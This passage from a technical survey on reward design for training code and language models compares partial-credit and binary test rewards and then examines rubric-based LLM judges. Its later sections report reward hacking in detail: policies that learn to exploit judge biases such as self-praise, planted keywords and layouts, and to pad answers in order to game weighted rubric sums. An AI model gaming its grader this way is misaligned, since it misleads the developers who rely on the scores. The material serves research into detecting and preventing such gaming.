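To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at the direction of single updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems on which all 16 programs failed at least one test. Partial credit should help most on these problems, because a binary reward gives all 16 programs the same score and so provides no learning signal. For each problem they sampled solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and kept the problem if one of the solutions passed every test. That left 392 problems, each with a reference solution that was not used to train the policy.

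They then applied one small GRPO step, computed from the 16 failed programs, and measured

Δ = log π′(reference) − log π(reference)

where π and π′ are the probabilities that the policy gives the reference solution before and after the step. If Δ is positive, the step has made a correct program more likely. Under a binary reward Δ is exactly zero, since there is no update. Under the pass-rate reward the values of Δ clustered tightly around zero. The policy did change, but on the whole it moved neither towards the correct solution nor away from it. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the reference to the group with a reward of 1, Δ became clearly positive under either reward. One complete program in the group did more than any ranking of the failures.

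When the step was repeated with one program at a time on 20 of the problems, some programs within a group pushed the policy towards the reference and others pushed it away. Their effects therefore largely cancelled out when added together.

For example, one problem asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given matrix, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries into a single integer and divided it by each entry in turn. The arithmetic is correct, but on large matrices the integer becomes so long that the program runs out of time. It still passed 84% of the tests. Another program in the group was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward therefore made the first program more likely and the second, which could have been repaired, less likely.

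To count such cases, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference and sort the programs into near misses, which a small patch could repair, and dead ends, which used a different core algorithm, fitted the tests by guesswork or were far too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one, so training reinforced a fundamentally wrong program and discouraged a nearly right one.

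The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and the information it is given. It comes from a judge that was shown each program's pass rate. Without the pass rates, the same judge found conflict in 41.9% of groups, and GPT-5.4 with the original instructions found it in 23.0%. Across all variants, the share ranged from 21.5% to 57.4%. It is also a poor measure of how much of each update is misdirected, because a group counts even if only one pair among its 16 programs is mismatched. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%.

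The probe follows only one reference solution, so it could miss an update that brings the policy closer to a different correct program. Small movements could also add up over hundreds of steps. But the final scores were flat, so it is unlikely that either effect produced much useful progress.

### How a common mediocre answer absorbs the policy

Conflict within a group explains why partial credit may achieve nothing. A separate line of theory explains how it can do damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy that has a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises or lowers the scores. If the answers have nothing in common, the score of an answer y changes at the rate

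π(y) × A(y)

that is, its probability times its advantage. (The advantage here is the reward minus the policy's average reward, with no division.) This product is the answer's pull. A good answer that the policy hardly ever gives has almost no pull, however high its reward.

Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and many bad answers earn −1 and share the rest. The average reward is then −0.818, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.818 and the mediocre one 1.618. Each answer's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.0018 for the best answer and 0.162 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's score rises about 89 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely even while its score is rising. Once the mediocre answer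 has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer's advantage has shrunk to about 0.2. Its product is then below 0.0002, and training has almost stopped.

If the mediocre answer instead counts as bad and receives a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.998. Only the best answer then has a positive advantage, so training pushes the policy only toward that answer.

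Shang and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. It assumes:

- a single prompt with a finite set of answers that share no features, so that raising one answer's score does not raise another's;
- one best answer, one mediocre answer whose reward is above the policy's starting average, and other answers that are all below that average;
- training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, with no luck of sampling.

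Training on the true reward, which gives a mediocre answer partial credit, can take longer to get close to the best result than training on an altered reward that gives that answer the minimum. The delay exceeds any given length if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The proof also bounds how long learning takes. If the best answer starts with probability p, the time needed is at most on the order of 1/p with the altered reward and at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward. The ratio between these bounds grows very slowly as p shrinks, and is only about 3, ignoring constants, when p is one in a million. So the delay can be arbitrarily long mainly because both times become enormous when p is tiny. The real gap may be wider, since these are only bounds. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy got stuck on the mediocre answer, and stayed stuck longer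 when the best answer was rarer.

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training. Giving a likely mediocre answer less reward than it deserves is a *beneficial* error when the best answer is rarer. An error is *benign* if the answer almost never occurs, or if its reward stays below the average so that the answer doesn't become more likely. A *harmful* error can be one where a bad answer earns the most and the policy learns to hack the reward. It can also be a moderate reward for a bad but common answer, which stalls the policy's progress toward the best answer even though the best answer still earns the most. Partial credit is an error of this last kind if only fully correct programs are useful.

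The classification is also somewhat useful outside code. Shang and colleagues used it to predict which of 13 learned reward models would train a language model best, by ignoring mistakes about answers that scored below average. This usually predicted better than plain ranking accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4, so the method still didn't capture most of what makes a reward work in practice.

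In a test of partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to write responses that met two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model was initially much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

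These results fit a simple calculation of pull, which is a group's share of the responses multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose half of the responses meet only the easy constraint and 1% meet both. If meeting one constraint earns half credit, the average reward is 0.26, and the half-right responses have a pull of 0.12, compared with 0.0074 for the fully right ones. Under the binary reward, the half-right responses have a slightly negative pull.

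But the starting frequencies alone don't determine whether partial credit helps. Shang and colleagues also found pairs of constraints with very unequal frequencies where the policy learned both quickly from partial credit, while the binary reward failed. Part of the reason may be that the theorem assumes answers share no features. In their wider analysis, a mediocre answer that resembles the best one need not delay learning, because making one more likely also makes the other more likely. If the two are opposed, the delay grows, and the policy may never learn the best answer. Near misses and dead ends in code seem to differ in the same way. A program with one wrong boundary check shares most of its text with the correct program, while the one with the enormous integer shares little beyond the first few lines.

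One compromise is to keep partial credit but weight it towards nearly complete programs. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. If the four example programs fail only on their last tests, they earn 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0, and the advantage of the program with eight passes falls from 0.69 to 0.51. But in a group without a complete program, squaring has the opposite effect under GRPO. If the four programs pass 8, 3, 0 and 0 tests, the advantage of the best one rises from 1.61 to 1.72, because squaring shrinks the second program's reward relative to the best one's.

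### Starting with partial credit and then withdrawing it

All of this favours the binary reward as long as the policy sometimes succeeds. If it never does, the binary reward can't push it towards a full solution. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a set of programming tasks called DELTA to study this case. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the puzzles could not have been in any model's training data. In the HAS family, the factory must accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

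GRPO training on 742 HAS puzzles made no progress with a binary reward. When the reward was the pass rate, the policy improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. At 768 programs per update, that is less than one fully correct program every 13 updates.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the rewards one after the other. They took the policy from the pass-rate run and continued training it with the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were complete. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles. They call the jump *grokking*, a term for sudden mastery after a long plateau. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model made the same kind of jump on HAS.

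Under the theory of pull, the pass-rate reward moved the policy from producing no fully correct programs to producing a few, but would have kept it there if left in place. After the switch, partly correct programs received no reward, and a lone success in a group got a large advantage. Sun and colleagues add that a 100-step warm-up also made training faster and steadier on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

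A warm-up does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles in the same game, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all its tests. An alternative is to train on easier puzzles first, but the choice of puzzles matters. After a first stage on basic puzzles, a second stage on pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but a second stage of about the same difficulty, on reading the colours as binary numbers, did not. This approach requires a closely related family of tasks, whereas a warm-up needs only the tests.

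Li and colleagues also switched from the pass rate to the binary reward but gained nothing, probably because they had less need of it. Their final models solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once, so most groups had complete programs to learn from. Still, neither run solved 774 of the 3,521 problems. Sun and colleagues argue that a large mixed collection dilutes the signal from any one hard problem, and the training figures support this. In Li and colleagues' 768 updates of 64 problems, each problem came up about 14 times, whereas each HAS puzzle came up about 36 times in 550 updates. All 742 HAS puzzles also call for much the same trick, so a success on one helped with the rest.

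### When each test stands for a requirement

In contest problems, most tests run the same algorithm on different inputs, so a program that passes 84% of them can still have the wrong algorithm. Tests for repository work can check separate requirements instead. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks in repositories and command-line environments. Experts wrote the tasks so that each stated requirement has at least one check of its own. An agent that passes 3 of 12 such checks earns 0.25. It earns 0 if it breaks any existing test, even if it passes all 12 checks.

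After one pass through the tasks, the model did better on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing repositories, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before training, the median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86% of its target tests, and 84% of the failed runs left all existing behaviour intact. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs and found that the original model tended to drop a requirement or to test only the cases its code already handled. These failures are near misses in Li and colleagues' sense, and rewarding them should move the policy in the right direction. But Mehta and colleagues report no training run with a binary reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from partial credit. A model this strong may have completed enough tasks to learn from those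 alone.

Weaker agents can fail so early that there is nothing to give credit for. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. When the run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16, and the model had not learned to repair any new bugs. The maximum reward was 0.37, so at least about 90% of that average must have come from something other than passing tests. The training set was also small, at about 280 bugs, and a single reward at the end could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

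### Why VeRPO gains where the controlled study finds nothing

VeRPO uses partial credit from contest tests and reports large gains, whereas Li and colleagues found no benefit from either the plain pass rate or weighting by difficulty. Much of this disagreement goes away when one compares the same kind of reward. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the plain pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on three of five benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench (29.6 against 30.5). Weighting by difficulty alone helped on Codeforces but lowered the score by almost two points on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries.

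The gains come from the full method, which differs from anything in the controlled study in three ways.

VeRPO weights tests so that a large number of easy ones don't outweigh a few hard ones. Suppose 84 easy tests have a pass rate of 0.9 within the group and 16 tests with large inputs have a pass rate of 0.2. A program like the one with the enormous integer, which passes only the easy tests, gets 84% of the maximum reward under a plain pass rate but about 20% under VeRPO's weights. This removes one cause of the conflict, but it doesn't help a nearly correct program that fails most tests because of a small mistake.

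VeRPO rewards partial and complete success at the same time, while Li and colleagues rewarded one or the other. Combining the two helps a little even when the partial reward is the plain pass rate. On LiveCodeBench, VeRPO's all-tests reward scored 30.6 alone, 32.0 with the pass rate added and 33.1 with the corrected weights.

VeRPO's average gain over the binary reward was more than twice as large when the policy could revise its program as when it had a single attempt, the setting Li and colleagues used. A partly correct program may be worth more when the policy can repair it.

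Other differences explain less. Model size is not the reason, since VeRPO also raised the average of Qwen3-4B by 3.5 points, while the same model lost 2.2 points with the plain pass rate in the controlled study. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation accounts for only part of the gain, because restoring it lowered VeRPO's Codeforces score by 2.4 points, about a quarter of its lead over the binary reward. The test suites are also about equally long, averaging 104 tests per problem in VeRPO's training set and 100 in LeetCodeDataset.

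Results from a third group hint that the exact weights may not be essential. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with COBALT, which gives partial credit in coarse steps and trains one revision at a time. After three revisions, the model scored 34.9 on LiveCodeBench, against published scores of 33.1 for VeRPO and 30.5 for the binary reward. The researchers warn that the training data and settings differ, so the comparison cannot rank the methods.

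The studies still partly conflict. Li and colleagues found the clearest harm from partial credit at pass@16, but Wang, Liu and colleagues report only pass@1. VeRPO may therefore raise the success rate of single programs while narrowing the range of problems that the policy can solve in many tries. The size of its largest gain is also uncertain. The final scores on Codeforces differ by 8.83 points, but the learning curves in the same paper show the binary run at about 34% and VeRPO at about 40%, a gap of about six points. An experiment that neither study included could settle the conflict. It would train a policy with VeRPO's weights in the single-attempt setting of Li and colleagues, report pass@16, and repeat the gradient probe on groups without a complete program.

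### A test to run before training

All these results depend on how often the starting model gives partly right and fully right answers, which a designer can measure before choosing a reward. The designer can sample 128 programs for each of 200 training problems and record, for each problem, the share that pass every test and the share that pass only some. This takes 25,600 programs, the same number that 25 updates use in the study by Li and colleagues.

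The table shows what these shares imply when half of the programs are half right and earn 0.5 under partial credit, while the remaining failures earn 0. The last column divides the pull of the half-right programs by the pull of the fully right ones.

| Fully right programs | Groups of 16 with at least one fully right program | Relative pull of half-right programs under partial credit |
|---|---|---|
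| 0.1% | 1.6% | 166 |
| 1% | 15% | 16 |
| 5% | 56% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.2 |

The two columns show that partial credit is most misleading where the designer most needs it, which is where a binary reward almost never provides a learning signal. Where partial credit is safe, the binary reward already provides enough signal on its own.

Success rates have to be kept separate for each problem, because an overall rate of 20% can mean that the model solves every problem one time in five, or that it always solves a fifth of them and never the rest, in which case a binary reward teaches it nothing.

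If the model solves most problems at least one time in twenty, a binary reward is the sensible default. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that training helps less on problems the model rarely solves. They grouped 250 held-out problems by how often a reference model reached a correct program within three attempts. Training with COBALT added 27.4 points on problems the reference model solved 25% to 50% of the time, but only 5.8 points on those it solved less than 25% of the time.

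If full solutions are rarer than that but do occur, the designer should read some of the highest-scoring failed programs. If a small patch would fix most of them, as with the dropped requirements in repository work, partial credit is likely to help the agent reach full solutions. If they use the wrong algorithm, it is safer to use larger groups with a binary reward, or a short warm-up that ends as soon as complete programs appear regularly. A language model can sort these programs, but results vary enough between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 that a sample is worth checking by hand.

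If no program passes every test, the sample may be too small. After 128 failures on one problem, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and at that rate almost a third of groups of 16 would contain a success. Zero successes over 100 similar problems would lower the upper limit on their average success rate to about 0.02%. A warm-up with partial credit is then worth trying, provided that programs differ in how many tests they pass. We can't tell from these results whether the warm-up will work, because a family like HAS and one like PREPEND can look alike at this stage. If the pass rate levels off during the warm-up and complete programs still do not appear, more of the same reward will not produce them.

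If hardly any program passes even one test, as in the SWE-bench run, nearly all programs score zero under either reward. The model then has little to learn from and needs easier tasks or worked examples first.

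## Rubrics and language-model judges: grading what no test can check

Much of what agents produce has no test suite. For example, an agent that investigates a server outage may have to write a report, and no program can check whether the report explains the cause well. A language-model judge usually grades such work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that are usually weighted. Developers also use judges to grade code readability and web sessions, which later sections cover.

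### From criteria to a number

In most recent work, each task has its own rubric. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes a typical procedure, in which a language model receives a question with an expert's answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for it. During training, the judge decides for each criterion whether the output meets it, and software computes the reward:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise.

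Suppose the rubric for the outage report has four criteria: naming the true cause (weight 4), giving a timeline (2), listing the affected services (2) and proposing a way to prevent a repeat (2). The cause is a hard requirement, because engineers who are given the wrong one will try to repair something that works. The table shows four reports from one group. In the last two columns, the reward is 0 whenever the cause is wrong.

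| Report | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Advantage | Sum with hard requirement | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cause | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| B | timeline, services, prevention | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | cause, timeline, services | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 1.51 |
| D | timeline | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.90 |

Training on the plain sum makes report B more likely and report A less likely, although only A names the right cause. With the hard requirement, training makes A more likely and B less likely, but a group in which no report finds the cause provides no training signal.

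A heavier weight is only a partial substitute. If the cause had a weight of 7, it would outweigh the other three criteria together, and A would beat B. But in a group where every report gets the cause wrong, the reports would still differ in their timelines and lists, and GRPO would turn those differences into full-size advantages.

Some rubrics also list faults to avoid, such as presenting a guess as a fact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy for each fault it avoids. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical answers, instead subtracts a penalty for each fault and raises negative totals to 0. Unless a total falls below 0, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a scale, which GRPO removes, so they give the same advantages. The second formula gives all answers with negative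 totals the same reward, even if some are worse than others.

### A judge with the answer key

The judge needs the true cause to mark the first criterion of the outage rubric. In *rubric-grounded reinforcement learning*, the judge receives reference material that the policy never sees. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from about 100,000 documents of the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

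GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, read the documents and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion listed required elements, expected terms and a way to check them. This step happened only once, so it could use a large model. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers, because each update required grading 2,048 of them (32 rollouts for each of 64 questions). It received the question, the answer, the rubric and the source passage, and could award part of a criterion's weight. If its output did not follow the required format, the answer earned 0.

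The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. Its share of the rubric points on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Supervised training on question-and-answer pairs from the same collection reached 41.8%. The policy also improved on tests that had nothing to do with the documents:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
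| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The 71.7% is hard to interpret because the same judge marked the answers in training and in the final test, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare its marks with those of people or other judges. The outside tests avoid this problem, but on GPQA, where each question has four options, the original model did no better than guessing, so part of the gain may come from handling the format better. They also did only one training run and made no comparison with a judge that lacked the passage or gave a single overall mark. The result therefore shows that the whole method can work, but not which parts of it matter.

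Bhattarai and colleagues also give a statistical argument for marking criteria separately. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, averaging them divides the variance of the error by

(Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

For the outage rubric, this is 100/28, or about 3.6, compared with 4 if the weights were equal. The argument fails for errors that the criteria share. A judge that gives too much credit to confident writing will probably do so on all four criteria, and averaging does not remove that error.

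### Learned graders before rubrics

Trained reward models are an older way to grade with a model. A reward model learns from pairs of outputs which one is better, then gives each output a single score without using written criteria. Zeng and colleagues trained one on about 300,000 pairs of programs to predict which programs pass their tests. In each pair, the better program passed more than 80% of the tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. Training widened the gap between the model's scores for the two programs.

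The code model was more useful for choosing among finished programs than as a training reward. When it chose from 16 Llama programs, its choices averaged 47.7%, compared with 40.9% for the Llama model's single default answer and 37.3% to 42.5% for the choices of three general-purpose reward models. As a training reward, it did worse than the tests when training started from a base model, as noted earlier, and about as well when training started from two instruction-tuned models (51.5% against 50.9% for the tests, and 55.3% against 55.9%). This is unsurprising, since a model that has learned to predict test results adds little where the tests are available.

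*Process rewards* are given for single steps of a rollout instead of its end result. In the ByteDance study *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) rewarded single lines of code. To label the lines, they cut a program off after a given line and had the policy complete it up to 20 times. If any completed program passed all the tests, the lines before the cut counted as correct. For a five-line program, they would first cut after line 3. If a completion passed, they would cut after line 4, and if every completion then failed, lines 1 to 3 were labeled +1 and lines 4 and 5 were labeled −1. The labels depend on the policy's skill, because a sound beginning that the policy cannot finish counts as wrong.

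A second model learned to predict these labels and gave a small reward at the end of each line, on top of the binary reward for passing the tests. The policy could get more of this reward by writing extra lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each line's reward by the number of lines. The policy could still get it by writing comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so the researchers gave comments a label of 0.

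On LiveCodeBench, ByteDance's Doubao-Lite improved from 28.2% to 29.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5% to 30.1%. Both runs used line rewards and also used the line-scoring model as the starting point for the model PPO uses to predict rewards. With line rewards alone, the scores were 28.9% and 28.5%. The choice of labelled programs had a larger effect. When the line-scoring model learned from all of them, Doubao-Lite scored only 26.9%, lower than without any line rewards.

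These results are now of historical interest. A gain of 1.6 points on 612 problems is about ten problems, and GRPO has no second model that could benefit from the better starting point. Masud and colleagues recommend process rewards only as a supplement to the final tests, which should still define success.

### How reliable judges are

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with a panel of three strong models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Against human experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly credited criteria. This is about as well as human graders agree with one another. The table shows how often each candidate agreed with the panel's majority, and how often it credited a criterion that the majority rejected.

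| Judge | Medical: same verdict | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: same verdict | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weak judges err mostly by giving too much credit. In training, this is more dangerous than giving too little, because the policy earns a reward for whatever triggered the mistake and will repeat it.

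Judges can disagree much more about whole answers than about single criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared a model's science answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from before training in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A single judge's marks also depend slightly on wording. Rewording medical answers without changing their meaning shifted the average reward by about one point out of 100.

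Bhattarai and colleagues set their judge to a low temperature, which makes its output vary less from run to run. Small errors still matter, because if the judge wrongly credits one report with a single criterion, that report gets a full-size advantage over others that deserve the same mark.

Some errors are systematic. Wolfe lists biases towards longer answers, the judge's own writing, answers in certain positions in a comparison and certain marks on a scale. If a judge gives most answers a 3 out of 5, the answers within many groups will have identical rewards. Judges also do poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a test for another fault, which it calls vacuous credit. The test is to delete the part of an answer that satisfies a criterion and have the judge mark the answer again. If the judge still gives credit for that criterion, it is not checking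 for the required content.

### When only the judge's score improves

A bias that does little harm in a one-off evaluation can dominate a training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, a particular layout or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus. The total reward kept rising, while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

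The policy found some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The words were already slightly more common in good answers, so ordinary training made the policy use them more, whereas self-praise was more common in bad answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Natural biases are probably weaker than this bonus, which is large on a scale where the researchers count anything above 0.5 as success. They propose a monitoring agent that reads the training logs and reports when the exploitation starts.

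Self-praise also appears without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge can give high marks to answers that merely claim to be correct. The paper's remedy is a stricter judge that must quote the text supporting each mark. When this judge re-marked the same answers, the average score fell from 0.83. The original judge had also become too easy to satisfy. After 600 training steps, it gave all eight answers full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric no longer separated the answers in those groups.

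Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular checkpoints, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that every judge on a panel rejected. During training, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward rose steeply throughout, while the panel's score soon levelled off.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. The HealthBench score kept improving and reached 0.316 at the end of training, whereas with the weak judge it peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. A better judge helps a great deal but does not remove the problem, and both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common, at 33% of cases, was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one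 part.

**Changing the criteria at every step.** A strong judge may cost too much to grade every rollout. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, only to check the policy every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

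Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion does not always earn reward. All rollouts in a group are graded with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. The table gives the strong judge's scores.

| Criteria left out | Medical: best | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
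| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slows the decline but barely changes the best score. On science questions, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, well above the late-training average of 57.4 for the run that left out criteria. Stopping at the right moment therefore helps more than leaving out criteria, though a developer could do both. Gains for smaller models ranged from zero to about five points, with one run per setting. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the rollouts differ most, but this lowered the medical score late in training to 27.0, below that of the ordinary run.

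Deciding when to stop training normally requires a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. In their four runs, this difference tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and gave a stopping point within 100 steps of the best one.

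Other remedies have less evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues used several judges together only for evaluation, and they suggest rewriting rubrics during training as a next step but did not test it. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training, which could be combined with any of these measures.

### Separate marks or one overall mark

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

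Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics is at fault. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require accuracy or the absence of a fault carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right. The researchers then varied how the criteria were converted into a reward.

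| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the reward is a weighted sum, the policy can make up for a missed decision with easy extras. In small edits to the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

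ProRubric, the study's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's reward only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This applies the hard requirement from the outage example to every group. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness compared with the weighted sum, and the stated failures account for about 2 of them. Both the weighted sum and the missing criteria contribute to the problem here, but the sum seems to contribute more. Because the groups' rewards are still added together, long answers still earn more, and the trained model's answers remained about three times as long as the original model's.

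Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark worked as well as ProRubric on medical questions, which weakens the statistical case for adding up separate marks. This differs from the plain mark out of 10 that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses as a baseline, where the judge has no rubric and at most a reference answer. On science questions, where the criteria describe steps of a derivation, an overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric. An overall mark also needs enough levels. When the judge gave a single yes-or-no verdict on all the criteria together, about two thirds of groups had identical rewards.

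ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for each group of criteria that must all be met. This creates a practical problem, because the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a compound requirement that was only half met. It may be safer for the judge to mark each criterion separately and for software to check that all of them are met, but neither study tests this.

No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to its starting level. That level somewhat overstates the quality of the untrained model's answers, which were cautious and left out most of what the detailed criteria required. But supervised training on example answers reached an appropriateness score of 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though it lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 41.1 to 36.0. Where good example answers exist, training on them may be a better first step than using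 any of these rewards.

### Adding checks that a program can run

A program can often check parts of a written output. For the outage report, a script could compare the timeline and the list of services with the server logs, so the judge would have to grade only the cause and the proposed prevention.

Designers have combined the two kinds of grader in several ways. *AutoRubric* (2025) rewards a correct final answer and adds a rubric score for the reasoning, equal to the fraction of listed checkpoints that the reasoning reaches. Posterior-GRPO, a stricter method for code that Masud and colleagues describe in their survey, gives the judge's reward for good reasoning only after the program has run successfully. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge can run up to three short programs to check an answer. If it still lacks evidence for a required property, the property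 counts as missing.

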